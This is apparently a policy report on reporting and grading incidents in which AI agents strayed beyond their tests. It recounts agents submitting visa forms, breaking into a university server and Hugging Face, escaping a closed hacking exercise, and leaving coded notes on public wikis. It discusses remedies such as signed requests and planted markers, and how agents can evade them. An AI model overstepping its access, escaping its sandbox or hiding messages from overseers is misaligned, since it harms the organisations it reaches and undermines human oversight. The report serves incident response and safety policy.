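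The visa applications were incomplete, but an agency that handles many applications has no particular reason to think an incomplete one came from a machine unless someone tells it. The other cases in the October report would have been even harder to spot, because each request would have looked like one from an authorised user. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Mythos 5 queried a local government's property map directly, using an access token that the site sends to every visitor's browser. It also used a state agency's public dashboard to reach a database that normally costs money.

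In a more serious case, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation. In a much less serious case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

Anthropic told every agency concerned and withheld most of their names at the request of some of them. Withholding the name is a reasonable courtesy to a university whose server may have had other flaws, but it also prevents journalists and researchers from asking the university whether the impact was as small as Anthropic believes.

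The parties described these events differently. Anthropic called them persistence, meaning that a model worked round an obstacle when it should have stopped. The White House's Super Intelligence Force called the same cases "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud ordinarily involves an intention to deceive, and in the visa case the transcript is the main evidence about intent. A consular officer who saw only the forms could easily have assumed fraud. Even when comparing records settles what an agent did, people may still disagree about who was at fault.

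### Cases that outsiders found, and Google's

Outside researchers discovered that agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. A wiki suits this purpose because visitors can usually edit its pages. Wikis also normally keep every past version of a page in public, so anyone could read the wiki's side of the record without asking permission. The developer's side was missing, because an edit history contains a username or network address but not the name of the company whose agent wrote the note.

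More sites were involved than the companies had disclosed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* relays a report that independent investigators had found OpenAI's agents communicating through more than ten previously undisclosed websites, in a test where they were not supposed to post on the web. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, also credits researchers and Albanese with revealing further cases. The owner of a small site can't judge whether a few coded notes did any harm beyond clutter without knowing what the notes were for, which only the developer can explain.

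In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express put the number of companies at three and called it the first known breakout by Google's AI. Other developers had already found such cases. Google's confirmation is weak evidence of how often Gemini does this compared with its rivals, because a developer that has reviewed few transcripts will have few incidents to confirm.

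Who discovers an event depends on the kind of trace it leaves. Hugging Face's monitoring caught an attack made up of thousands of actions. The developers found less conspicuous events by searching old transcripts, and the researchers found what agents had written in public. If an agent submitted one plausible form to an organisation, and the agent's developer never searched the transcript of that run, none of these methods would detect it.

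### How long recipients waited

| Case | Date of event | Detection | Notice to the recipient | Time from event to notice | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 20 July | 7–9 days | Access to production systems, credentials and private code |
| Australian statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, in August | 10 September | 84 days | Access to non-public files; no evidence of access to personal data |
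| One visa application | May 2026 | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | 130–160 days | Not processed |
| Nineteen visa applications | August; year disputed | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | 38–68 days if 2026; 403–433 if 2025 | Not processed |

The detection date for the visa cases comes from the White House statement that Curi and colleagues reproduce, which says Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September.

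Most of each delay passed before the developer detected the event. In the Australian case, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find the event, depending on when in August it did so, and then another 10 to 40 days to send an email. In the Philadelphia case, detection took 72 days and notification took nine. Better monitoring would speed up detection. Notification is a matter of procedure, and a company could cut that delay to a day or two with a list of contacts and someone assigned to call them.

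The shortest wait in the table is also a misleading sign of OpenAI's efficiency, because Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI called. On 20 July Hugging Face gained an explanation, which still mattered a good deal because until then it had to plan for a criminal who might come back. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement was still open when its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

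Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa case prompted the task force's first action. In a statement, the task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not specify a number of days. It also said that Anthropic should provide "remediation services" to affected organisations and any Americans who had been harmed. Remediation goes further than notification, though a department that processed none of the 20 forms may have little to remedy.

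### Identifiers and signed requests

The most direct remedy is for developers to attach an identifier to every request an agent makes, containing the company's name and a number for the run. The recipient's log would then show whose agent made the request, which it currently doesn't. A website owner who didn't understand a request could send the run number to the developer, who would look up the transcript.

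A plain label is easy to forge because anyone can write a rival's name on a request. Cryptographic signatures solve this problem. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The developer's software uses the secret key to compute a signature from the contents of each request, including the destination and time, and the recipient checks it against the public key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, and because the signature covers the time and destination, nobody can usefully copy an old one onto a request to another site. A standard for signing web traffic this way already exists.

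In Philadelphia, a signature would have let the tip site set the message aside, or at least mark it as machine-written before a detective saw it. The State Department could have rejected the visa forms on arrival. Services Australia could have found OpenAI's name beside a refused request in June and asked about it, assuming somebody read the log.

Signatures would have helped Hugging Face much less. The agents there reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended, and an agent that bypasses the approved exit also bypasses the software that adds signatures there. Relaying traffic through a stranger's account has the same effect. Signatures therefore work for agents that stray while using their normal connection, as in most of the October cases, but tend to fail in the break-outs that people worry about most.

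Criminals won't sign their agents' requests, and neither will most people who run downloadable models at home, so a missing signature can't show that a visitor is human. Developers also have a commercial reason not to sign, because many websites would block any visitor identified as an agent. A developer that signs all its agents' requests may sell a less useful product than one that doesn't, unless websites agree to admit signed agents on reasonable terms.

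Privacy is a stronger objection to identifying customers' agents than to identifying agents in tests. If someone asks an agent to read about HIV treatment, a permanent identifier would let every site it visits link that question to the person's other errands. Developers can limit this by using a new random number for each run and keeping the list that connects numbers to customers. A site would learn that the visit came from, say, an OpenAI agent, and would need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to learn more. Some tracking risk remains because the developer holds the list. Developers could start with internal tests that involve no customers, where there is hardly any privacy to protect.

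### Somebody to call

The developer needs an address for urgent notices, and the recipient needs to read what arrives there. Many organisations publish a security contact in a standard file on their website, which software can find automatically. Before a test, a developer could collect these contacts for any site it expects its agents to visit, but not for sites they reach unexpectedly.

Hoax messages are a problem for both the developer and the organisation it notifies. If the developer signs its notice with the same key that signs its agents' requests, the recipient can confirm the sender in seconds. Calling a number on the developer's official website would work nearly as well and needs no new technology. The notice should give the exact times, the addresses the agent used and the text it sent, so that the recipient can search for them. If the developer writes only that its model may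 have accessed the website in June, a small agency has to read a month of logs.

Affected organisations also need a way to find out whose agent was on their systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face had thousands of logged events and no idea which company to call. A shared desk, run by the developers or by a government agency, could take a few details from a victim and pass them to every large developer, each of which would search its own records for a match. In Hugging Face's case, the stolen credentials or the storage account would have been enough. These details could reveal the victim's weaknesses, so the desk would need strict limits on what it passed on and to whom. It would also receive false claims from people with ordinary website faults. Developers should probably pay for the staff to sort these, since their agents create the work.

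### Keeping logs long enough

A notice is of little use if the recipient has already deleted its logs. Among the cases in the table, web logs kept for 30 days would have covered only the Hugging Face breach. Logs kept for 90 days would also have covered the Australian agency's case, with six days left, and the Philadelphia police's, with nine, but not the May visa application or the January break-in that Anthropic found in August. An organisation may keep a submitted form after deleting its web logs, but a break-in may leave traces only in the logs.

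Keeping everyone's logs for a year would catch most of these cases, but it would mean storing the browsing records of millions of people who did nothing unusual. Thieves could steal those records and lawyers could demand them, and under European data-protection law organisations should keep personal data no longer than they need it. Storage also costs money, which matters more to a volunteer running a wiki than to a ministry.

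It makes more sense for the developer to have the longer duty to keep records. A list of every outside address its test agents contacted, with times, reveals little about strangers' browsing habits and takes up little space compared with the transcripts. Recipients could keep full logs for about three months, and security alerts, refused requests and changes to files for longer. This reduced log would still show the pattern that mattered in Australia, a refused request followed by a successful one from the same visitor.

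### Planted markers

A recipient can plant a marker in its own system, such as a fake password or an invented customer record that no employee has any reason to use. If somebody uses it, the recipient gets an alert and knows which part of the system the intruder reached. This works without identifiers or the developer's help, so it covers the agents that signatures miss.

Developers can also mark each test run with a unique string of characters. If that string later appears on an outside website, anyone who finds it can trace it to the run, provided the developer keeps a register of the strings. The credentials that connected OpenAI to Hugging Face worked like an accidental marker, because both companies could recognise them and few other people should have had them.

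Markers reveal an agent's access only if the agent touches them. An agent that fills in a public form will never touch a fake password, so markers would not have helped in Philadelphia or at the State Department. They also need upkeep, because a new employee may set one off by accident and a capable model may recognise one as bait and avoid it. Still, a few well-placed markers cost very little, and with them the two companies that missed Claude's break-ins might have learned that somebody had been inside.

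### Guidance for the people on the receiving end

The TechRadar column criticises the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA for addressing the organisations that train and test agents, and not those whom agents affect. The writer co-founded a security firm and so has a commercial interest in victims getting more attention, but the complaint is largely fair. The guidance does tell developers to notify compromised parties and share timelines with them, but this helps those parties only if the developer has noticed the event, accepted responsibility and decided to contact them.

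An affected organisation that nobody has notified is in the position Hugging Face was in on 16 July, usually with fewer engineers. Advice for such organisations would have to explain how to tell an agent's traffic from a person's, what to save before the logs expire and which developers to ask. It should also explain how to check that a notice is genuine, and warn against accusing the owner of the network address that connected directly to the organisation's systems, who may be another victim.

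## Setting up a channel that people will report to

Someone who holds half the record of an event may lose a job, a customer or a lawsuit by sharing it. American aviation has spent fifty years making it easier for pilots to decide to report. People suggest its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) more often than any other model for AI, although several parts of it work only because the people reporting are pilots.

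### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

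The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following spring. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their certificates, and AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* relates that the agency recognised this would discourage people from trusting the programme. So the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead, and NASA began operating the system in April 1976. NASA does aviation research as well as space flight, and it has no power to punish pilots or airlines.

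### From the form to the database

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace fills in a form, online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly retired or active aviation people, and NASA doesn't let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

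The analysts first look for reports of crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the federal accident investigators, all with the names still attached. If a report describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever has the authority to fix it.

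Analysts then group reports about the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may phone the reporter at this point to clear up anything confusing. NASA then returns the strip with a date stamp and keeps no copy of it. It removes identifying details from the report, adds the account to a public database, and destroys the original. The FAA's official guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

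Pilots have good reason to keep the returned strip, because it proves that they reported. The FAA promises not to use the report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. It may still learn of the violation some other way, perhaps from a controller. In that case it can make a formal finding against the pilot, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

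- The pilot reported within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot lacks the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years.

In June 2026, NASA received 11,992 reports, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 35 alerts, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Since 1976, it has received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

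Most alerts are about ordinary problems. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X on a stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake the area for one in use. Another was about two charts that showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits. The FAA agreed to correct the charts.

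NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In a report it reprinted in August 2026, a controller described a light aircraft on a collision course with a jet approaching Teterboro, near New York, and wrote that controllers had been "screaming about this for years".

### What the reports cannot show

Because reporting is voluntary, nobody knows what share of events gets reported, so even with an accurate count of flights, the reports would not show how often events happen. Monthly reports rose from 8,846 in February 2026 to 11,992 in June, which could be due to more summer flights or to a union reminding its members to file. The FAA tells users that they should not generally use the database to determine distributions or trends.

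No one checks most of the accounts, either. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. Some people may also slant a report to look less at fault, though the FAA thinks this is becoming rarer.

Once NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original, it cannot ask the reporter what happened next. This matters little in aviation, since pilots usually know the outcome when they report, but it would have mattered a great deal in Philadelphia. If an Anthropic engineer had reported the homicide tip to a similar system on 28 September, the entry would still list the outcome as unknown today.

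An AI channel therefore needs some way to ask the reporter questions later. It could keep the reporter's contact details until somebody establishes the outcome, or for a fixed period such as a year, and then destroy them. Or it could give each reporter a random code, as some whistleblowing hotlines do, so that they can log in later and answer questions without giving a name. The code is safer for the reporter, but it works only if the reporter logs in again.

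### Airline programmes that keep the names

Airlines run a second kind of channel that does allow follow-up. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to a committee of three: one member from the airline's management, one from the employees' union or group, and an FAA inspector. The airline's programme manager knows who sent each report and may remove the name before passing the report on.

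Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee can interview people and investigate the event. Its members then have to agree on whether to accept the report and what should change, although they need only find the decision acceptable, not ideal. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. The employee may have to retrain, and loses the protection if they don't. The committee rejects reports that involve recklessness, deliberate violations, crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification.

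When the committee recommends a change to the airline's procedures, the airline may refuse, but the programme manager has to record the reason. Each year the committee reviews whether past changes worked.

In 2009 an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general called these FAA programmes potentially valuable but found that poor guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse" (AIN, *DOT IG*, 2009). The inspector general wanted the FAA to stress that the programmes were not an amnesty. The FAA has since rewritten the guidance, but the design still creates a risk, because three people who must agree, and who will meet again next month, have some incentive to be lenient with each other's cases.

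For AI, the committee may be a better model than the more famous NASA system. A committee that included the developer, an outside agency and someone from the organisation an agent had reached would have both halves of the record. It could also keep each case open until the outcome was known.

### What changes when the reporter is an AI company

Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed in 2023 that AI should adopt aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach to reporting. He argued that catalogues of AI incidents rely on press reports, which come after the harm. He also argued that developers and deployers should have incentives to share near-misses, so that others can learn how serious incidents were prevented.

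The diagnosis seems right, since press reports do miss most near-misses. It is less certain that the remedy would work, because an earlier attempt to copy aviation failed. US railways have a confidential reporting system that NASA also runs, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Counting companies may understate how many workers the system covered, since railways vary greatly in size. Still, NASA's reputation evidently didn't persuade most companies to join.

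Pilots have a strong personal reason to report. They need a certificate to work, and sending a form within ten days may keep the FAA from suspending it. AI engineers and most chatbot users have no such certificate to lose. Pilots can also die in the accidents they fail to prevent, whereas an engineer isn't physically harmed when their agent breaks into a stranger's server.

Removing names protects pilots because there are so many of them, but it would protect an AI company much less. In July 2026, an account of an agent that escaped a hacking test and took credentials from a site that hosts AI models would have pointed to a handful of laboratories, and anyone who followed the news could have narrowed it down further. Removing enough detail to hide the company might also remove what other developers needed to find the same fault.

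A pilot is also there when the event happens. Nobody at Anthropic watched its model write the tip, and only whoever found the transcript ten weeks later could have reported it. A channel that relies on witnesses would miss events like this, so developers would have to submit what they find through monitoring and searches of old logs. The ten-day rule would need adapting too. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which would just meet a ten-day limit counted from discovery. But the FAA also counts from the date when a pilot *should* have been aware, and one could argue that a company should notice within about a week that its model has written to the police.

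Airline programmes also depend on unions, which Wei and Heim describe as virtually non-existent in the AI industry. Without a union, an employee would sit on a review committee only as long as the employer allowed it. Voluntary reporting in aviation also relies on friendly relations between the FAA and airlines, but similar relations between an AI agency and a few very rich companies could look like regulatory capture.

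### Who would report, and to whom

The people who might report an AI event are afraid of different things, so a single promise of immunity would not suit them all.

| Reporter | What they may know | What they risk | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | An event in the logs or in a test | Their job; a claim that they broke a confidentiality agreement | A secret identity and a ban on retaliation |
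| Developer as a company | The transcript and the likely cause | Penalties, lawsuits, bad publicity | Limits on using the report against it |
| Deployer | Complaints, and how its product used the output | Customers; a dispute with the developer | A contractual right to report, and similar limits |
| Nurse or other licensed professional | The error and what followed | Discipline by an employer or licensing board | A waiver like the pilots' |
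| Ordinary user | What appeared on the screen | Usually only privacy | Confidentiality |
| Recipient | The consequences | Publicity about weak security | Confidentiality, and help in finding the developer |

A nurse who catches a wrong dose is the closest match to a pilot. She was present, knows the outcome, and could lose her licence. A health channel could offer her something like the protection the FAA gives pilots who report, if licensing boards agreed to it. ECRI's confidential channel for patient-safety reports can protect her identity, but it cannot bind a licensing board.

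California's SB 53 protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers. Most near-misses are much less serious, so the law might not protect an engineer who reports an odd form submission.

Developers are the obvious first choice to run a reporting channel for their own users. But Wei and Heim found that not all developers offer a way to report harm, and that existing forms do not always record what the harm was. China has required AI services to provide user reporting channels since 2023. But a company's own channel is of little use to an employee who thinks the company is the problem.

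Independent databases such as the AI Incident Database can take reports from anyone but cannot grant legal protection. Most of that database's top contributors come from civil society, not from the companies that hold the transcripts. A trade body would understand the technology better, but its members fund it and may prefer not to disclose near-misses.

In their comparison, Wei and Heim favour a government agency without regulatory powers, because people trust an agency that cannot fine them. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make its own oversight look poor. In the United States, NIST has no regulatory powers, and its October guidance already invites developers to send it near-misses. But the guidance also directs developers to the NSA, and the White House task force has described disclosure as a national security duty. The FAA's promise not to use pilots' reports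 against them is written into federal regulations. NIST's guidance is voluntary and cannot stop another agency from using what a developer sends, so a developer's lawyer may advise against reporting.

A single entry point would help people who don't know which agency to call. The US Coast Guard runs one for spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each report to the right agency. US cybersecurity lacks a single entry point, and 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

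### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Some systems are meant to help others learn from an event, and some to hold a company responsible for it. Few try to do both, because the aims call for opposite designs. Promising confidentiality and not imposing penalties helps with learning, but to hold a company responsible, a regulator needs to know who did what and be able to act on it.

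Several industries therefore run more than one reporting system. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, as well as compulsory accident reports and a public hotline that can lead to enforcement. In nuclear power, the US regulator requires plants to report and can penalise them, while the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate systems for countries to share lessons.

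The benefits of accountability are, if anything, easier to measure. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

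ASRS has no comparable figure. NASA credits it with contributing to several safety changes, including a rule against distracting activities in the cockpit at critical moments, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. This doesn't make ASRS a failure, but its standing as the "gold standard" rests on trust, the volume of reports and particular fixes rather than a measured fall in accidents.

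*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes several reporting routes under one framework. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, professionals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have a separate, easy route. Every system would collect the same minimum set of facts, with additions for particular fields, and an independent agency would investigate the most serious cases.

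Dixon and Frase argue for combining reporting routes because each one misses things. Voluntary reporting in healthcare left out incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. The two databases that were actively collecting AI incidents from the public classified harm differently, which made it hard to combine their records. Dixon and Frase also suggest collecting some data automatically, which suits events that no human witnessed.

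However, the proposal defines an AI incident as an event in which somebody experienced harm, so near-misses would have to be added. A common form also creates a risk that the proposal's outline doesn't resolve. If an engineer's confidential report ends up in the same database as a company's compulsory one, a regulator could match the two by date and model. Agencies can share a format without sharing files, and the FAA and NASA have kept their files separate for decades. The separation would have to be just as strict for AI, and stricter for events that only one company could have caused.

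### What AI companies tell each other

The airline whose plane missed the mountain in 1974 had no way to send TWA a warning that could have saved TWA's passengers. AI companies do have a channel for sharing warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Those exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot tell how often members use the channel or whether a warning has ever led to a fix. Moonshot, which has also disclosed escapes from its tests, was not among the signatories.

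Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that AI developers still relied heavily on public announcements to learn about each other's incidents. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI went public about Hugging Face on 21 July. OpenAI had known since 5 July that its agents had compromised JFrog's software. If OpenAI had described the problem to other developers when it told JFrog, Anthropic might have started looking more than two weeks earlier.

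Companies have reasons not to report near-misses. A detailed account of a failed test can show a company's rivals what it is training and how. Wei and Heim also list antitrust law among the things governments should clarify, since competitors who discuss when to pause a model could appear to be colluding. A short notice could avoid most of these problems. To check its own tests, Anthropic needed to know only that agents in a supposedly closed hacking exercise had reached the internet, and how.

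Cybersecurity firms already exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI. Such a centre could tell other developers about a fault without naming the company that reported it. With so few developers, they might guess which company it was, but a guess is weaker evidence in court than a signed admission.

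### Safe harbours and lawsuits

A safe harbour is a legal promise that people who report under set conditions will not suffer certain penalties for it. The argument for one is that people might not report without it. The FAA says that much of the data in airline programmes would otherwise be unobtainable. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Physicians may not act as they said they would, and the same research found that fear of identification persists even in anonymous systems.

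Lawsuits are a separate problem from regulators. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process known as discovery, and a frank report on what failed would be among the first things a plaintiff asked for. Companies may respond by writing less down, which leaves everyone worse informed. NASA largely avoids this problem by destroying the original reports. An AI channel that kept names and reports while it waited for outcomes could be ordered to hand them over, so it would probably need a statute to protect its files.

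The people an AI system harms have the best argument against safe harbours. Protection for pilots covers one person's honest mistake, but protection for AI developers could cover a large company's decision to save money on monitoring. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. A badly drafted safe harbour would let AI companies hide problems too, by reporting an event to a confidential channel and then refusing to discuss it.

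One compromise, based on the aviation rules, is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. The FAA can still investigate a violation it learns about from another source, and an airline can still discipline an employee on independent evidence. Similarly, a safe harbour would cover the analysis a developer sends to the channel, but a court could still obtain the transcript in the usual way.

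But this compromise works only if independent evidence exists. Hugging Face had its own logs, whereas a person questioned by police because of an invented tip would have nothing that pointed to an AI company. The protected report might be the only document linking the tip to the company. The developer should therefore lose the protection if it fails to tell the recipient promptly or fails to preserve the transcript.

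The FAA's other conditions fit AI developers poorly. The FAA excludes deliberate violations, but no one at a developer intends its agent to break into a hospital, so nearly every such event would count as inadvertent. A better criterion would be whether the company had ignored an earlier warning or knowingly run a risky test without a monitor. The five-year condition depends on earlier enforcement findings, so a company that no regulator has ever penalised would keep its protection however many incidents it reported.

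The hardest condition to adapt is the exclusion of accidents, because a developer that doesn't know whether anyone was hurt can't know whether its report qualifies for protection. If developers lost protection whenever an apparent near-miss turned out to have injured someone, they would have a reason not to find out, just as they would if they had to report only incidents that caused harm. But if they kept the protection and it also blocked compensation, an injured stranger would go uncompensated so that the industry could learn from the incident.

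It is probably better to treat penalties and compensation separately. A regulator would not penalize a developer for an inadvertent event if the developer reported it promptly, told the recipient and helped to find out the outcome, even if that outcome was bad. The injured person could still sue for compensation, using the transcript that the developer had to keep.

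## Grading an event when its outcome is unknown

A working reporting channel will bring in more events than anyone can investigate, so somebody has to grade them to decide which to take up first. Grading by outcome is easiest, but for AI events it mostly sorts reports by how much anyone happened to find out. A death gets the top grade, and an event with no known harm goes to the bottom, even if nobody checked for harm.

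Grading by outcome would mislead even if every outcome were known. Suppose two nurses ask a chatbot the same question and it tells both to give ten times the correct dose. One mentions the answer to a colleague, who spots the error, and the other gives the injection. The model made the same error both times, so a developer that graded one event as a disaster and the other as trivial would be grading whether a colleague caught the error.

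### Lucky escapes rated as successes

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether this bias extends to near-misses. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a failure, or a near-miss where chance averted the failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after the near-miss as after the success, and worse after the failure.

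In later experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. In one, everyone saw the same failure data, and one group also saw a paragraph of near-miss information. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier course. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, and propose that near-misses lower the felt risk without necessarily changing the calculated risk. If that is right, a grader could state the correct probability of harm and still treat the event as minor. However, these were exercises with little at stake, and a trained grader using a form might do better.

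A good outcome carries some information. Someone who knows nothing about a spam filter, and considers every catch rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, should expect it to catch half of all spam messages. After seeing it catch one, they should expect it to catch two-thirds, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that the next spam message gets through.

How people describe a near-miss also affects what they do next. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports experiments on hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. When people saw a past near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, they took it as a sign of resilience, underestimated the next danger and did less to protect themselves. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, they took it as a sign of vulnerability and took more precautions.

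Both descriptions often fit the same event. In the Philadelphia case, the filter worked, which suggests resilience. But it may have worked because the model had left the tip's name and contact fields blank, which suggests vulnerability. Similarly, the software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code, but a more tired volunteer might have accepted it. Anthropic found it reassuring that one of its models had stopped attacking a real company, until replays suggested that the model would seldom stop. A grader therefore needs a method that doesn't depend on which description comes to mind first.

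### The nuclear regulator's precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The programme estimates how close each event at a power plant came to damaging the reactor core, which can lead to a release of radiation.

Analysts use event trees to estimate the risk of core damage at a nuclear plant. A tree starts with a disturbance, such as the loss of grid power, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails. Each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding up the chances of all the paths that end in core damage gives the total risk.

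To grade a real event, analysts set the probability of whatever went wrong, such as a grid failure, to 1. But equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing, so a plant gets no credit for a backup generator that happened to start. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what went wrong.

When equipment is out of order but nothing disturbs the plant, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted, so a fault that went unnoticed for a year gets a higher grade than the same fault repaired in a day.

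Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event is generally a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, though the threshold is higher for some reactor shutdowns. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at one in 1,000 or higher. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

A 1994 event at the Wolf Creek plant shows how far this can depart from grading by outcome. Operators carried out two operations at the same time without permission, and 9,200 gallons of cooling water drained from the reactor system into a storage tank. They realised the problem at once and closed a valve. The only result was that the cooling water warmed by seven degrees Fahrenheit, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at three in 1,000.

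In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant had cracks and other damage at the top of its reactor vessel, and some of its emergency cooling equipment might not have worked. These problems received a combined grade of six in 1,000, although no disturbance occurred. In July 2024, South Texas 1 lost outside power and its reactor shut down automatically. That event was more dramatic at the time, but its grade was four in a million.

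Most reports never reach this kind of analysis. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, and reviewers screened out 141 of them with a checklist. Analysts studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. They added a tenth that an inspection had uncovered.

Grading is worthwhile because the risk is so unevenly spread across events. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others. None of the 74 damaged a reactor core, so a system based on outcomes would have given them all the same grade.

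Analysts also check whether separate faults overlapped. If one emergency generator was broken for a month and the plant took the other out of service for five days of that month, those five days were far more dangerous than the rest. AI developers could run the same check fairly easily. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months on its contractor platforms, and a dangerous answer from a model there during that period deserved a higher grade than one given when the filters were on.

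### Event risk classification in aviation

An airline can't build a reactor-style model for every report. An aviation working group developed event risk classification, which grades an event using two questions. The first is what the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated into one. The second is how effective the remaining barriers were between the event and that accident.

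ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, distinguishes an event's most credible outcome from its worst one in its guidance *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). Almost any fault on an aircraft could kill everyone on board if enough else went wrong, so a scale based on the worst case would put most events at the top.

The answers place the event on a four-by-four grid, with a score from 1 to 2,500. When an airline adds up its scores for the month, one event with the top score counts as much as 2,500 with the lowest. Graders don't have to guess how likely the event was, because it has already happened. They still have to judge the barriers, which ICAO acknowledges is somewhat subjective.

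For the wrong dose, the most credible accident is serious injury to the child. The barriers are harder to assess because they depend on the ward, and the chatbot's developer doesn't know which ward the nurse was on. If a pharmacist there checks every child's prescription before the drug arrives, a strong barrier remained when the chatbot gave its answer. But if the nurse was about to take the drug from a cupboard, her own memory may have been the only barrier left. The same output deserves different scores in these two cases.

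ICAO lists other limitations that matter if AI companies want to use the method. Someone first has to describe the barriers in the field where it will be used. The working group designed it only for aviation, nobody has reviewed it since 2010, and the group no longer meets. The method also assumes that accidents happen as a chain of steps, which suits a wrong drug dose better than thousands of agents leaving each other messages on public websites.

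### How close two aircraft came

An "airprox" is a situation in which a pilot or controller believes that the distance between aircraft may have compromised their safety. The UK Airprox Board grades each case from A to E. Its *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019) says that category A cases avoided a collision largely through "providence". The right-hand column below comes from the Board's *Assessment Summary Sheet for UKAB Meeting on Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026).

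| Category | Meaning | Cases in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious risk of collision | 2 |
| B | Safety not assured | 6 |
| C | No risk of collision, but safety degraded | 11 |
| D | Too little information, or conflicting evidence | 1 |
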